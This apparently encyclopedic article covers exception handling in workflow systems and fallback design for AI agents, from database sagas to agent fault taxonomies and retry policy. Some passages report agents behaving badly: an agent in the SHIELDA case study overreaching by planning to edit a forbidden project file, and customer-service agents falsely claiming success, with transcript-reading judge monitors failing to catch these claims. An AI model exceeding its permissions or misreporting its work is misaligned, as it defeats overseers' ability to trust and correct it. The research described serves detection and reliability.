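# Workflow exception handling and fallback design for AI agents

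## Workflow systems, exceptions and AI agents

Workflow exception handling is the part of process automation that deals with failed steps and cases that do not fit the plan. For example, a payment bounces, a supplier stops answering, or a customer asks for something the process designer never considered. Database and workflow researchers have studied such events since the 1980s. Their solutions were to retry the step, undo or make up for earlier steps, return to a saved state, change the plan, or call in a person. Developers now give some of the same work to AI agents, which are language models that pursue a goal by choosing and making calls to other software, and these agents encounter the same failures. A fallback is whatever an agent or its surrounding software does when the intended action fails or should not go ahead.

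### How a workflow system runs a process

A workflow system is software that routes work through steps laid down in advance. Much of the vocabulary comes from the *Terminology & Glossary* (1999) of the Workflow Management Coalition, a non-profit standards body. The plan is called the process model. It defines a network of steps, their order, the conditions under which the process starts and ends, and the people or programs that take part. One run of the model is a case, such as the handling of one insurance claim. Each step of a case produces one or more work items, and the system assigns each item to a person or a program. A component called the engine reads the model and moves each case through the steps.

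A workflow engine executes a process that someone has drawn in a design tool. *Workflow Exception Patterns* (Russell, van der Aalst and ter Hofstede) describes the stages of a single work item. The system offers the item to one or more people and allocates it to one who accepts. That person starts it, and it ends as completed or failed. The engine records these states, so an administrator can see how far a case has progressed at any time.

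Workflow systems grew out of the office automation of the 1970s. Skip Ellis and colleagues at Xerox PARC built a series of prototypes called Officetalk, in which users worked with an inbox, an outbox and forms while an underlying process model drove the system. Michael Zisman built a similar prototype, SCOOP. Few applications succeeded, and according to van der Aalst, in *A Decade of Business Process Management Conferences*, research almost stopped for a decade. It revived in the 1990s along with a wave of commercial products. Many people then expected workflow systems to take the ordering of work out of individual programs, as database systems had successfully done with data storage. That happened only in part. Van der Aalst finds stand-alone systems mainly in industries such as banking and insurance, and other workflow engines embedded in larger business software. Workflow engines still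 in use include Camunda, Flowable and products from IBM and SAP. *A Process Harness for Uplifting Legacy Workflows to Agentic BPM* (2026) describes them as providing rigorous structural guarantees but having little capacity to adapt to unanticipated situations.

All of this rests on the premise that a procedure can describe the work. Field studies of offices found otherwise. People often treated procedures as guidance and adapted them to the situation in front of them, as Mourão and Antunes (2009), in *Using WfMS to support unstructured activities*, recount. An exception is an event or situation that the normal course of the process does not cover. If the designer foresaw it, it is an expected exception, and the designer can attach a response to it, called a handler. A sold-out hotel is an easy example. An unexpected exception has no handler, because nobody foresaw it. (Eder and Liebhart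 drew this line in 1995, in a classification that also has two classes for technical failures.)

Early commercial systems had no separate place for exception handlers, so designers had to draw an extra branch for every step that might fail. In *Exception handling in web service processes*, Jannach and Gut consider this unworkable even for very small processes because the models become too complex. The added recovery steps can also make the system less fault-tolerant.

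### Transactions and long-running work

Workflow researchers took their first ideas about recovery from databases. A database transaction is an atomic group of actions, which means that either all of them take effect or none do. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, compared it to a wedding. The minister asks each partner in turn, and they are married only if both say yes. A transaction that succeeds commits, and its effects last. If it fails, it aborts, and the system undoes its effects.

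In most database systems, a log and locks make this possible. The system logs each change so that it can later restore the old value. It also locks each record that a transaction uses, so that conflicting transactions have to wait. Without the lock, a second transaction could read a half-finished result and commit work based on it. If the first transaction then aborted, the system would have to undo the second one too, which it cannot do once the second has committed.

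Locks cause little delay if they last only a second or two. They were normally that brief in 1981, when, by Gray's account, the largest airlines and banks had about 10,000 terminals but only about 100 transactions active at any instant. If a transaction stays open for three days while a customer considers an itinerary, every seat and room it has touched stays locked, and shorter transactions queue behind it. Deadlocks, in which two transactions each wait for the other, also become common. Their frequency rises with the square of the number of concurrent transactions and the fourth power of transaction size. Going from 100 concurrent transactions to 10,000 would therefore cause 10,000 times as many deadlocks, and doubling the size of each transaction would multiply that figure by 16.

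Rollback is also limited when a process spans several companies. A customer thinks of a trip as a single transaction, but the airline and the hotel each see only their own part. Once the airline commits the booking in its own database, the travel agency can only ask for a cancellation.

Gray's solution was to let only active transactions hold locks and to accept a lower degree of consistency. Each step commits separately, and other people can see its result immediately. The process as a whole is then no longer atomic, because the earlier steps have already committed when a later one fails. Instead, it needs compensation, a new action that makes up for a completed one. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) introduced the term "saga" for a series of separately committed steps, each paired with a compensation.

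### The same trip as a workflow and as an agent's task

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, give an example of what can go wrong when an agent acts in the world. A customer wants a hotel, a flight and a rental car for the same dates. The hotel and flight bookings go through and the customer pays for both, but the car booking fails. The hotel and flight bookings are side effects, changes that remain after the task has failed.

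A workflow designer would plan for a failed car booking before any customer called. The specification of BPMN, a standard graphical notation for process models, contains a similar trip example, which Jannach and Gut walk through. The flight and hotel bookings sit inside a frame that marks them as a transaction, and each has a cancelling task attached to it. The process charges the customer only after both bookings succeed. Adding a car takes one more booking and one more cancelling task. If the car booking fails, the engine runs the cancelling tasks for the completed bookings, as the diagram specifies, and then notifies the customer that the trip is unavailable. For more serious errors, the engine follows a separate path that cancels nothing and goes directly to an error-handling step.

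An agent booking the trip starts with a request in ordinary language and a set of tools for searching, booking and cancelling. The model makes a tool call, which is a request to outside software that may change something in the world. It reads the result and chooses the next call, repeating this until it determines that the goal has been reached. No diagram sets out the steps in advance. When the car company returns an error, the model receives it as text and chooses what to do next. It might try the same company again, look for another one, or find a train that makes the car unnecessary. The train would be a better outcome than any in the BPMN diagram, where the customer loses the flight and hotel if the car is unavailable. The model might also stop and report the failure, leaving the paid flight and hotel bookings in place.

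A developer could try to write recovery code for the agent, as a workflow designer does for a workflow. Perera and colleagues consider this untenable because the developer would have to anticipate every path the agent might take. The order of recovery also matters. If the agent chose an airport hotel because the only remaining flight landed at midnight, the hotel booking depends on the flight booking, and the recovery code has to account for that dependency even though no diagram records it.

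### What changes when the model chooses the steps

Workflows and agents can both use language models, but they differ in how the next step is chosen. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, defines workflows as systems in which language models and tools follow "predefined code paths", and agents as systems in which the model directs its own process. By this definition, a program that always asks a language model to pick a flight, then a hotel, then a car is a workflow.

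Some designs combine fixed workflows with agents. *Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa, 2026) distinguishes who carries out a step from who directs the process. A person, a rule-based program or an agent can fill either role, so an agent may handle a single work item inside a fixed process. *Agentic Business Process Management* (2026) describes agents that choose how to act within externally set limits, called a "process frame". The older methods still apply to the fixed part of such designs. They are hardest to apply where an agent directs the whole process, as in the trip example.

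An agent can also take different paths when the task and the tools' outputs stay the same. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 office tasks, such as looking up a contact or scheduling a meeting, and ran each task ten times per model, for 1,140 runs. The tools were simulations that always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the model. To compare two runs, Yagubyan counted the fewest tool names that had to be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one sequence into the other, divided that count by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracted the result from one. Identical sequences score 1. If one run books hotel, flight and car and another books flight, hotel and car, they score only 0.33 because two of the three positions differ.

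The sequences were mostly alike, with an average score of 0.87 over all tasks. The arguments of the calls, such as search terms and dates, overlapped less, at 0.69, and the final answers matched word for word in fewer than 5% of comparisons. Vague requests made both the sequences and the arguments less consistent. Variation in the sequences predicted failure, but variation in the arguments did not. Where the sequences were most stable, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% where they were less stable. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may well score higher. Even harmless variation in arguments matters for recovery, because a cancellation has to name the booking made in that run.

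*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but in a varying order. Across 24 months of model releases, large gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability. Better models may therefore fail less often without becoming much easier to predict.

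Even if an agent were perfectly repeatable, designers would not have a complete process model. Yagubyan's test environment had ten tools and allowed up to ten rounds of calls. Even with one call per round, that permits ten billion ten-step sequences of tool names, not counting the arguments, many of which are free text. Most of these sequences make no sense, but the rest are still too many for a designer to write a handler for each.

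### What workflow research assumed

The classic methods of exception handling depend on four assumptions. Workflow researchers stated some of them openly and built others into their designs.

1. The designer knows the possible paths in advance. Russell and colleagues describe workflow systems as generally based on a model that maps out all possible execution paths, and they note that one can specify handlers only for expected types of exception. If something happens for which the system has no procedure, it may have to halt or ask for human input, as Dumas and colleagues point out. Not everyone in the field believed that designers could foresee enough. Mourão and Antunes regard predicting every possible cause of failure at design time as very difficult or even impossible.

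2. The system detects each failure and its type. Russell and colleagues assume that an exception is a distinct event, that it occurs at a specific point in time and concerns one particular work item, and that the system can detect both the event and its type immediately. The type then determines the handler. The failed car booking fits this description if the rental company returns a clear error. A car booked for the wrong week does not, since every call succeeds and no error appears.

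3. Every step has a known undo. In the BPMN drawing each booking comes with its cancelling task. Gray thought that supplying such actions would be no major burden for programmers, because in most applications they already existed. Airlines and hotels do have cancellation procedures, at least up to some deadline and often for a fee. An agent with broader tools, such as one that can send email to anyone, can take steps for which nobody has prepared an undo.

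4. A competent person is available. Workflow systems hand most work items to people in any case, so somebody is usually at hand when a step goes wrong. Gray suggested that if all else failed, the compensating transaction could send a human the message "Help, I can't handle this". Mourão and Antunes consider human involvement mandatory when the organisation has no rule or past experience to go by. For the stranded trip, somebody would have to read the message before the cancellation deadlines pass, work out from the agent's record of calls which bookings exist, and have the authority to cancel them.

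## Classifying exceptions

A workflow engine uses the type of an exception to look up the handler, so somebody has to define the types before the first case runs. A useful type groups events that call for the same response. A full hotel and a full flight can share a type if a travel agency responds to both by trying another supplier. A crashed hotel website probably needs its own type.

### Eder and Liebhart's four classes

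Most later work starts from the classification that Johann Eder and Walter Liebhart published in 1995. Mourão and Antunes (2003), in *Workflow Recovery Framework for Exception Handling*, describe its two classes of failure and two classes of exception:

- A basic failure happens in the systems underneath the workflow engine, such as the operating system, the database or the network. For example, the connection to the airline drops during the flight booking.
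- An application failure happens in a program that carries out a step. The hotel's booking program might crash when it receives a date in the wrong format.
- An expected exception might be a car company with no cars left.
- An unexpected exception arises when the process model does not match reality. Halfway through the booking, the customer's employer might ban its staff from flying with the chosen airline.

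A problem can move from one class to another. In *Workflow Recovery* (1996), Eder and Liebhart suggested treating a failure as an exception if the system cannot resolve it at the level where it occurs. Mourão and Antunes extend this to three levels. For example, if the connection to an airline drops for a second, the network software restores it and nobody notices. If it stays down, the engine treats the outage as an expected exception and runs the handler for an unreachable airline. If the handler does not help, the engine treats the outage as an unexpected exception and alerts a person.

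*Contributions to Exception Handling in Workflow Management* (Eder and Liebhart, 1998) later defined an exception as a case in which an activity does not deliver the desired result, whether because of a lasting system failure, outside circumstances or a process that does not suit the situation. This definition covers the car booked for the wrong week, but someone or something still has to notice the mistake.

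The distinction between the two kinds of failure is still used because it points to different remedies. Temporal's *Crafting an Error Handling Strategy* (2025), training material from the maker of a workflow engine, separates platform failures from application failures. Platform failures often call for forward recovery, which means continuing from the point of failure, for example by retrying. Application failures often call for backward recovery, which means undoing earlier changes, for example with a compensating transaction.

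Unexpected exceptions are much less uniform, and Mourão and Antunes divide them further, using a scale from empirical studies of organisations. In an "established" exception, the organisation has a suitable rule but nobody can find it. In an "otherwise" exception, it has rules for the normal event, but they only partly fit the case. In a "true" exception, it has no rule. An agent that can search the company's travel policy may well resolve an established exception by itself, but for a true exception somebody has to decide what the rule should be.

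### The 2006 exception patterns

Eder and Liebhart's classes describe where a problem comes from, but Russell and colleagues classified the responses as well. In 2006 they reviewed the research literature and existing products for events that a system can detect and usefully react to, and arrived at five types of exception. A work item failure means a step cannot continue, perhaps because a program crashed or a clerk gave up on it. A deadline expiry occurs when, for example, the hotel has not confirmed by six o'clock. Resource unavailability covers both missing data and missing people, such as a manager on holiday who alone can approve an expensive fare. An external trigger is a signal from outside the work item, such as a customer phoning to cancel the trip. A constraint violation breaks a rule that should hold throughout the process, such as a limit on the total price.

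A handler then has to settle what happens to the affected work item, what happens to other work, and how to repair any damage. For the work item there are fifteen options, which depend on how far it has progressed:

| State of the work item | Options |
|---|---|
| Offered to one or more people | Leave the offer open; offer it again, possibly to others; force it to fail; force it to complete |
| Allocated to one person | Leave it with that person; give it to someone else; offer it again; force it to fail; force it to complete |
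| Started | Let it continue; restart it with the same person; give it to someone else; offer it again; force it to fail; force it to complete |

If the engine forces an item to fail, the steps after it do not start. If it forces the item to complete, those steps start as though someone had finished the work.

For other work, the engine can continue the case, remove some or all of its remaining work items, or remove such items from every case that follows the same process model. An airline's bankruptcy might justify the last option, since it affects every customer with a booking in progress. For recovery, the engine can do nothing, roll back or compensate. Combining the 15 ways of handling the affected work item with the three options for other work and the three for recovery gives 135 combinations, which Russell and colleagues call patterns. Only some of them suit each type of exception,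 from 13 for a constraint violation to 30 for a missed deadline.

Each pattern has a three-part code. In SFF-CWC-COM, SFF means that the work item has started and the engine forces it to fail, CWC means "continue workflow case", and COM means "compensate". Suppose the agency has paid a deposit for the car when the car company reports that it has no cars left. The engine stops the car booking, marks it as failed and runs a compensation task that claims back the deposit. The flight and hotel bookings stay in place, so the customer travels without a car. If the middle part were RCC ("remove current case"), the engine would also remove the remaining steps. If the designer also named the flight and hotel cancellations as compensation tasks, the result would resemble the BPMN drawing, in which the whole trip is cancelled. SRS-CWC-NIL restarts the booking and changes nothing else.

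Designers can attach a handler to a single task, a group of tasks, a whole process or every process in the system, and the most specific handler takes precedence. A handler's response can also depend on the data. In an order-handling example, if a credit check for less than $100 fails, the process continues to the next step, but if the sum is larger, the credit check restarts. Handlers can also have several steps. If a warehouse worker misses the deadline for picking an order, the engine reassigns the job and checks whether the goods can still leave within 48 hours. If they can't, it credits the customer's account with a small sum. The new worker then starts picking from the beginning.

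### Why products left most of it out

Russell and colleagues checked five commercial workflow systems and three process languages, including BPMN, against their patterns. Only deadlines had wide support, and none of the eight could handle an unavailable resource. Many tools also offered little choice of response. IBM's WebSphere MQ supported three patterns, all of which leave the work item and the case as they are and take no recovery action. Only two of the five systems could handle a failed work item, generally when a user aborted it. Staffware and COSA had some support for external triggers, and FLOWer had some for constraint violations. The languages did better, though only for work items already in progress.

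One likely reason is that modellers seldom drew exceptions, so vendors saw little demand, but the evidence for this is indirect. In *How Much Language Is Enough?*, zur Muehlen and Recker (2008) counted the symbols in 120 BPMN diagrams from websites, consulting projects and training seminars. The average diagram used 9 of the 50 symbols, and the symbol that links a step to its compensation never appeared. Method and Style's *On How Much BPMN Do You Need*, a practitioner's reply, notes that error events attached to a step had a frequency of 0% in that sample. It rejects as absurd the idea that vendors should use such counts to measure importance.

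*A Study on the Usage of the BPMN Notation*, by Compagnucci, Corradini and colleagues, found a similar concentration in a much larger collection of 54,500 models. These used a later version of the notation, which had 267 distinguishable elements. The six most common elements in process models all belonged to the basic set. More than a third of the models came mainly from student exercises, so professionals may draw exceptions more often than these figures suggest. Still, the trade column *BPMS Watch* repeats the conventional wisdom that exceptions are 20% of the work and cause 80% of the problems. If that is even roughly right, it is odd that the models neglect them.

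Modelling exceptions is also laborious. Lerner, Christov and colleagues (2010), in *Exception Handling Patterns for Process Modeling*, found that people often do their normal work in a fairly standard way, but that learning what they do when something goes wrong takes much more questioning. Compensation was rare in the models they studied, and they suspect this was because their modelling language, Little-JIL, made it hard to express. If so, vendors may omit a feature because it is missing from models, when it is missing because modellers' tools don't support it.

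The form of the 2006 patterns may also have hindered adoption. Lerner and colleagues object that Russell and colleagues combined the available mechanisms without considering which combinations people use or what problem each one solves. A designer can't tell from a code such as OCO-CWC-NIL when to choose it. The broad types were easier to adopt. Packt's *Classifying exceptions*, part of a handbook for Oracle's BPM Suite 12c, lists system exceptions, business exceptions, deadlines and external triggers, but it too omits unavailable resources.

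### Patterns named after common problems

Lerner and colleagues started from processes they had modelled in medicine, elections, labour mediation and software development, and looked for responses that recurred. They found eight and gave each a name. Most of their examples happen to come from planning a trip:

| Pattern | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered alternatives | Try the options in a fixed order | Try the conference hotel, then other hotels |
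| Unordered alternatives | Try the options in any order | Start with either of two flight-booking sites |
| Immediate fixing | Repair the problem, then continue | Ask the airline to correct the name on a ticket |
| Deferred fixing | Note the problem, continue and repair it later | Choose seats later because the seat-selection site is down |
| Retry | Change something and repeat the failed activity | Move the dates and make the reservations again |
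| Exception-driven rework | Redo an earlier step after discovering its error late | A nurse's calculation does not match a prescribed dose, so the doctor enters it again |
| Reject | Refuse to continue | Give up the trip because there is no flight, before booking anything else |
| Compensate | Cancel, and undo completed work | Cancel the hotel and car because there is no flight |

They then applied the list to two detailed process models, one of breast cancer chemotherapy and one of online dispute resolution. Of 78 exceptional situations, 76 fitted one of the eight patterns, and immediate fixing was the most common, with 36. The close fit is less impressive because the patterns came from the same team's modelling work, and one team member had built the chemotherapy model. Exception handling took up 207 of the 467 steps (44%) in the chemotherapy model and 108 of the 209 (52%) in the dispute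 resolution model. Mourão and Antunes cite an earlier estimate that exceptions account for almost half of the working time in an office.

In ten situations, one pattern was nested inside the handler of another, and nine of these inner patterns were ordered alternatives. People dealing with a problem seem to work through a list of fixes, starting with the one they prefer. An agent can do the same when the car company turns it down, even if no designer has written the list.

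### SHIELDA, a classification for agents

*SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adapts the 2006 approach to agents. It identifies 36 types of exception from 55 papers, selected from 1,761 candidates. It classifies them by which of 12 parts of the system they affect: goal, context, reasoning, planning, memory, knowledge base, model, tool, interface, task flow, other agents or external systems. It also records whether each type arises during reasoning and planning, during action, or in both phases.

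Some of the types would have been familiar in 2006, such as an unavailable tool, which is a missing resource. Many others are new because a workflow engine does not interpret requests or form beliefs. When a user of a music-teaching agent complains "this is too slow", the agent has to work out whether they mean the playback or the pace of the lessons. An agent may assert something false even though its knowledge base has the right answer. Its memory can contain material planted by an attacker, facts that are no longer true, or a correct record of a different task that the agent mistakes for a relevant one. Its plans can also be faulty, as when an agent in one travel-planning test chose accommodation with a three-night minimum for a two-night trip.

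Zhou and colleagues credit the 2006 paper for their division of each response into three parts, and the two schemes are very close:

| Part of the response | Russell and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The failed step | 15 options, depending on the state of the work item | 40 "local handling" mechanisms, such as rewriting the prompt, switching tools or asking a person |
| Other work ("flow control") | Continue the case; remove its remaining work items; do so in all cases | Continue; skip the step; abort the task |
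| Repair ("state recovery") | Nothing; rollback; compensation | Nothing; rollback; compensation |
| Combinations | 135 possible | 360 possible, 48 listed |

The options for the failed step have changed most. In 2006 they mainly covered who should do the work, while for an agent they mainly cover what information it receives and which tools it uses. The newer scheme has no option for stopping work on other cases. An agency with 200 agents booking flights on an airline would need that option if the airline went bankrupt.

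The repair options stay the same, but only ten of the 48 listed patterns use them. Four roll back and six compensate. In SHIELDA, a failed call to the car company is a "tool invocation exception", and the software retries with growing pauses and no state recovery. If the retries fail, it passes the problem to a person, another agent or a backup program. The flight and hotel bookings stay in place until one of them acts.

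Zhou and colleagues tested the framework on a single case, using AutoPR, an agent that proposes changes to software projects on GitHub. They asked it to add a reviewer and record the request in a text file, and worded the task so that the agent would probably overreach. It did, planning to edit the file that controls the project's automation, and GitHub rejected the change because the agent lacked permission. Zhou and colleagues classified this as a "protocol mismatch", for which the first response was to retry, but retrying could not have worked because the agent would still lack permission. They then traced the forbidden file back through the logs to the agent's plan and reclassified the problem as faulty task structuring. The response was a new prompt telling the agent not to touch such files, and the next attempt succeeded.

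This shows that the cause of an exception can lie much earlier than the error message, and that the right response depends on finding it. It is weak evidence that the software can find the cause, because Zhou and colleagues analysed the logs by hand to simulate the component that would do this. They also concede that the permission error, the only exception they tested, did not fit any of the 36 types well. If the classifier picks the wrong type, the right handler may never run.

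Overlapping types make such mistakes more likely. For example, Zhou and colleagues use the same incident to illustrate both "task dependency exception" and "missing information". In that incident, one agent in a multi-agent system found that a login required a phone number but did not report this to its supervisor, which kept submitting the wrong details. The overlap is harmless if both types have the same handler, but otherwise the response depends on an arbitrary choice of label.

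### What a classification gives an agent designer

The most obvious use of a fault taxonomy is as a checklist, which is better drawn from real failures than from papers. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) began with 13,602 documented faults in 40 agent systems. In a survey, 83.8% of developers said the resulting taxonomy covered the faults they had met, though some wanted more on errors of meaning and on coordination between agents. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) is narrower. Only twelve of the issues it examined (1.3%) concerned error handling. Five were exceptions that the software did not handle properly, and seven were failed recoveries that left partial results behind after an error. In one, a safety check stopped an agent's response but left it in the conversation history. Testing only whether a handler runs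 would miss this kind of fault.

Classification can also show which problems an agent is likely to solve by itself. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks that agents carry out through business software, sorted errors into 31 types and measured how often agents recovered. When agents had documentation for the software, they recovered from 54.8% of execution errors, in which a call fails and returns a readable message. When they had left out part of a task, they never recovered, with or without documentation. Extra checks are therefore more useful at the end of a task than after a call that returns a clear error. Agents also switched tools in only 7.6% of runs, so if a designer wants an agent to try other suppliers in a set order, programming that order may be safer.

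A finer division of exceptions is worth having only where it changes what happens next. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents that run on small models, divides errors by the response they need. The software retries after a transient error, calls for intervention after a persistent one and stops at once after a critical one. Three classes are easier to apply consistently than 36. The software must also be able to recognise each class. Gong (2026), in *Orchestrating Workflows with Declarative Deterministic—Probabilistic Composition*, presents a workflow language with an exception type for hallucination. The system does not yet detect hallucinations automatically, so the handler runs only if the programmer adds a check.

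Designers can attach exception handlers to an agent's tools, but not to its steps, which do not exist until the agent chooses them. The ten tools in Yagubyan's experiment allowed ten billion sequences of calls, but handling the five exception types of 2006 for each tool would require at most 50 handlers. For the car-booking tool, designers can write rules for whether to retry and how to reclaim a deposit. Whether to keep the hotel depends on what else the agent has booked and why, so they cannot settle that in advance.

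Even with a list of exception types, designers can write handlers only for the types they expect. An agent can at least attempt a response to an error that nobody classified, which a workflow engine cannot. Whether it should depends partly on the stakes. Lerner and colleagues accept improvisation in planning a trip, where a late or imperfect result may be tolerable. For heart surgery, they insist that the team agree beforehand on how to respond to every undesirable event it can foresee. An agent therefore needs a default response to unclassified exceptions, and the sensible default differs between a hotel search, which leaves nothing to undo, and a payment.

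## Detecting failures and retrying steps

A handler or a default response runs only after something has detected a problem. Workflow systems usually detect problems through an error code, a missed deadline or data that breaks a rule. Agents receive error messages too, but many of their failures produce none.

### How workflow systems detect trouble

SAP's *Exceptions in the Workflow Definition* describes how one commercial workflow engine responds when a program fails and returns an error code. If the designer has drawn a branch for that error in the process model, the engine marks the failed step as completed and follows the branch. If there is no branch and the error is temporary, the work item stays in process.

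A service that never responds sends no error code, so designers also set deadlines. *Policy-Based Exception Handling in Business Processes* (Hamadi and Benatallah, 2004) gives the example of a flight booking that has had no response after one day. The engine skips it and continues with the next step, which in the paper's diagram is the hotel booking. Before allowing this skip, the designer should make sure that the customer can reach the hotel some other way.

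Other problems begin outside the step the engine is running. Mourão and Antunes, in *Supporting Direct User Interventions in Exception Handling in Workflow Management Systems*, retell an example from Casati and colleagues (1999). A customer of a car rental company phones to report an accident, and the company has to repair the car and reschedule every later rental of it. Casati sorted expected exceptions by the event that triggers them: a task starts or ends, data changes, a set time arrives, or something happens outside the system, such as the phone call. Task starts and ends have a fixed place in the process, but the other events can occur at any point, which makes them hard to draw in a flow diagram.

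Event-condition-action rules sit outside the diagram. When the event occurs, the system checks the condition, and if the condition holds, it carries out the action. Dayal and colleagues developed such rules around 1990 to separate the detection and handling of exceptions from the rest of the system, and Casati and colleagues used a language for them called Chimera-Exc. A rule for the trip could look like this:

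- **Event:** a booking is new or has changed.
- **Condition:** the car's pick-up date differs from the date on which the flight lands.
- **Action:** hold the payment and alert a travel clerk.

This rule would catch the car booked for the wrong week, even though every call succeeded. It would also raise a false alarm if the flight lands at 23:50 and the customer collects the car after midnight. In *A unified framework for exceptions in workflow/process models*, Borgida and Murata (1998) define exceptions as violations of constraints like this one, and pay particular attention to what happens if a violation is allowed to stand. If the clerk approves the midnight pick-up, later steps can no longer assume that the two dates match.

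Such rules suit agents better than most workflow methods do because they depend on the data, not on the steps that produced it. The rule works whether the agent booked the car first or last. But it needs a structured record of the bookings, and an agent's conversation history isn't one. Someone also still has to think of the constraint.

### Failures that return no error

Agents often fail to detect an exception or its type immediately, even at the first call, contrary to what Russell and colleagues assume of a system. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026), a set of add-on components for agents, describes services that return the web's standard success code, "200 OK", with a text such as "Service under maintenance", which agents often mistake for a correct final answer. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) separates signalled failures, such as a timeout, from unsignalled ones, in which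 the status indicates success but the content is empty, cut off or corrupted. In its results, this difference accounts for almost all of the variation in whether models report the failure or assert values that the tool never returned.

*Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a collection of scientific tools, attributes silent failures to the whole chain from the agent through the connecting software to the tool, rather than to the tool alone. A warning from the tool can get lost on the way to the agent even if each part passes its own tests.

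*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often agents notice faults. Six models worked on 24 tasks in simulated environments, including a file system and a travel-booking service, for a total of 1,920 runs. In most runs, the test software introduced a single fault. Three of the four kinds of fault produced an explicit error, while the fourth returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20 to 60 percent or a list with an item missing. Another model, which was not told whether there had been a fault, judged from the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

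| Fault | Agent reported a problem | Same end state as a fault-free run | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% | 0.0 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.5 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.5 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.9 |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.6 |

Agents reported a problem in 26.8% of the runs where the call had succeeded, so some of the 58.8% may be false alarms that happened to coincide with a fault. The wrong values did little damage to the end state because the test changed only what the agent read, and the usual harm was a wrong answer to the user.

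Kraishan instructed one pair of models to check after every call whether the result was as expected, but this did not improve detection of wrong values, which went from 60.6% to 59.6%. Models with extended reasoning had a fault detection rate 9.3 percentage points lower than the versions without it, although they changed their next action more often. None of the six models tested was among the strongest available in October 2026, and stronger models may detect more faults.

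An agent can also misjudge the effect of its own actions. *From Language to Action* (2026) tested language models that controlled a simulated robot and called an "End-Task" tool when they considered the job finished. It compared their judgment with the state of the simulated world and found that models sometimes counted a failed task as a success. An agent booking through a website could similarly mistake a page headed "Your selection" for a confirmation.

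### False reports of success

A failure rate alone does not show how many failures go unnoticed. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), a study of computer-aided design agents, defines a silent-failure rate. This is the share of attempts where the agent produces a valid solid shape and reports that it is done, but the design fails at least one check. Crashes and admitted failures do not count.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 published customer service runs by eight families of models on the tau2-bench benchmark. The agents changed flights, processed returns and solved phone problems, and the benchmark compared the final state of the database with the correct one. Of the 1,730 failed runs, 616 ended with a false claim of success (36% of failures and 6% of all runs). The share of failures that ended this way ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking,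 whose reasoning tended to explain why the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

False claims made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 48% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could independently check the state of the phone. Advani treats this explanation for the difference as a hypothesis, since only one of the three settings had such a customer. It is plausible because a customer who can check the phone can more easily contradict an agent that wrongly says it works.

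A common way to monitor agents is to have another language model read the transcript and judge the outcome. Advani tested five judge models with several prompts and measured how often a judge rated a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and no combination of model and prompt scored above 0.65, even when the judge received the full specification of the correct result. The judges treated confident closing language as evidence of completion, but false successes also end with such language.

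A simple statistical classifier, trained on word patterns in labelled transcripts, scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. If the operator reviewed the 10% of runs the classifier rated most suspicious, they would catch 72% of false successes, compared with 13% using the best judge. Half of the flagged runs would be false alarms. The classifier also needs training examples from the field where it will be used. When it was trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, it scored only about 0.7.

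### Checking the outcome

Where software can query the real state, doing so is more reliable than any reading of the transcript. After the agent reports that it has booked the trip, a program can request the bookings from the airline, the hotel and the car company and compare the dates. An even simpler check is to search the log for calls that could change anything. If the task was to cancel a booking and the log contains no such call, the report of success must be wrong. In a second benchmark, a collection of everyday app tasks, Advani found that false successes often came from agents that had only read data.

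Checks during the task leave time to recover. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, derive them automatically from the results of earlier, fault-free runs. Their software looks for regularities that held in every example:

- A field in the result repeats a value from the request, as a confirmation repeats the pick-up date.
- A number, such as a price, is always positive.
- A field takes only a few values, such as "confirmed" or "cancelled".
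- One date never comes before another.
- Two amounts have a fixed relation, such as a payment that equals the total of the items.

If a new result breaks one of these regularities, the monitor attaches a warning but leaves the agent free to act. In tests on difficult workflows, a version of this monitor flagged 79.6% of the faults that had no error message and 1.4% of correct results. It flagged 46% of a separate set of faults modelled on real incidents, which included kinds that its list of regularities didn't cover.

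Checks like these compare a result with the agent's request, so they would miss a car that the agent requested for the wrong week. The trip rule above would catch that error because it compares the bookings with each other. Neither check would detect that the customer had asked for a different city. Someone has to compare the result with the customer's original request. In one production system that Panthi and Abdelfattah cite, a person reading the output was the first to catch 70% of the silent failures.

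### Retrying a step

Once software has detected a failure, the simplest response is usually to retry the step. Retrying makes sense for a transient error, such as a dropped connection or an overloaded server, but it won't fix a permanent one, such as a sold-out flight or a missing permission, unless the request changes. Web services often indicate the kind of error with a status code. Code 503 means that the service is unavailable and 429 means that the client has sent too many requests, so waiting before retrying may help. Code 403 means that the server refuses the request, and it will normally refuse the same request again.

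Software should wait between retries, because an overloaded server recovers more slowly if every client keeps calling. A common method is to double the wait each time. If the first wait is one second, five attempts are separated by waits of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, or 15 seconds in total. Developers usually add a random amount to each wait so that 200 agents that lost their connection to an airline at the same moment don't all retry together.

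The number of attempts also needs a limit, and the limit has to cover every layer. If the network library makes three attempts per call, the booking tool calls the library three times, and the agent calls the tool three times, the airline receives 27 requests. Letting only one layer retry is simpler. For transient errors, retries are best handled by ordinary code around the tool, since waiting eight seconds requires no judgement and the code can repeat the request exactly.

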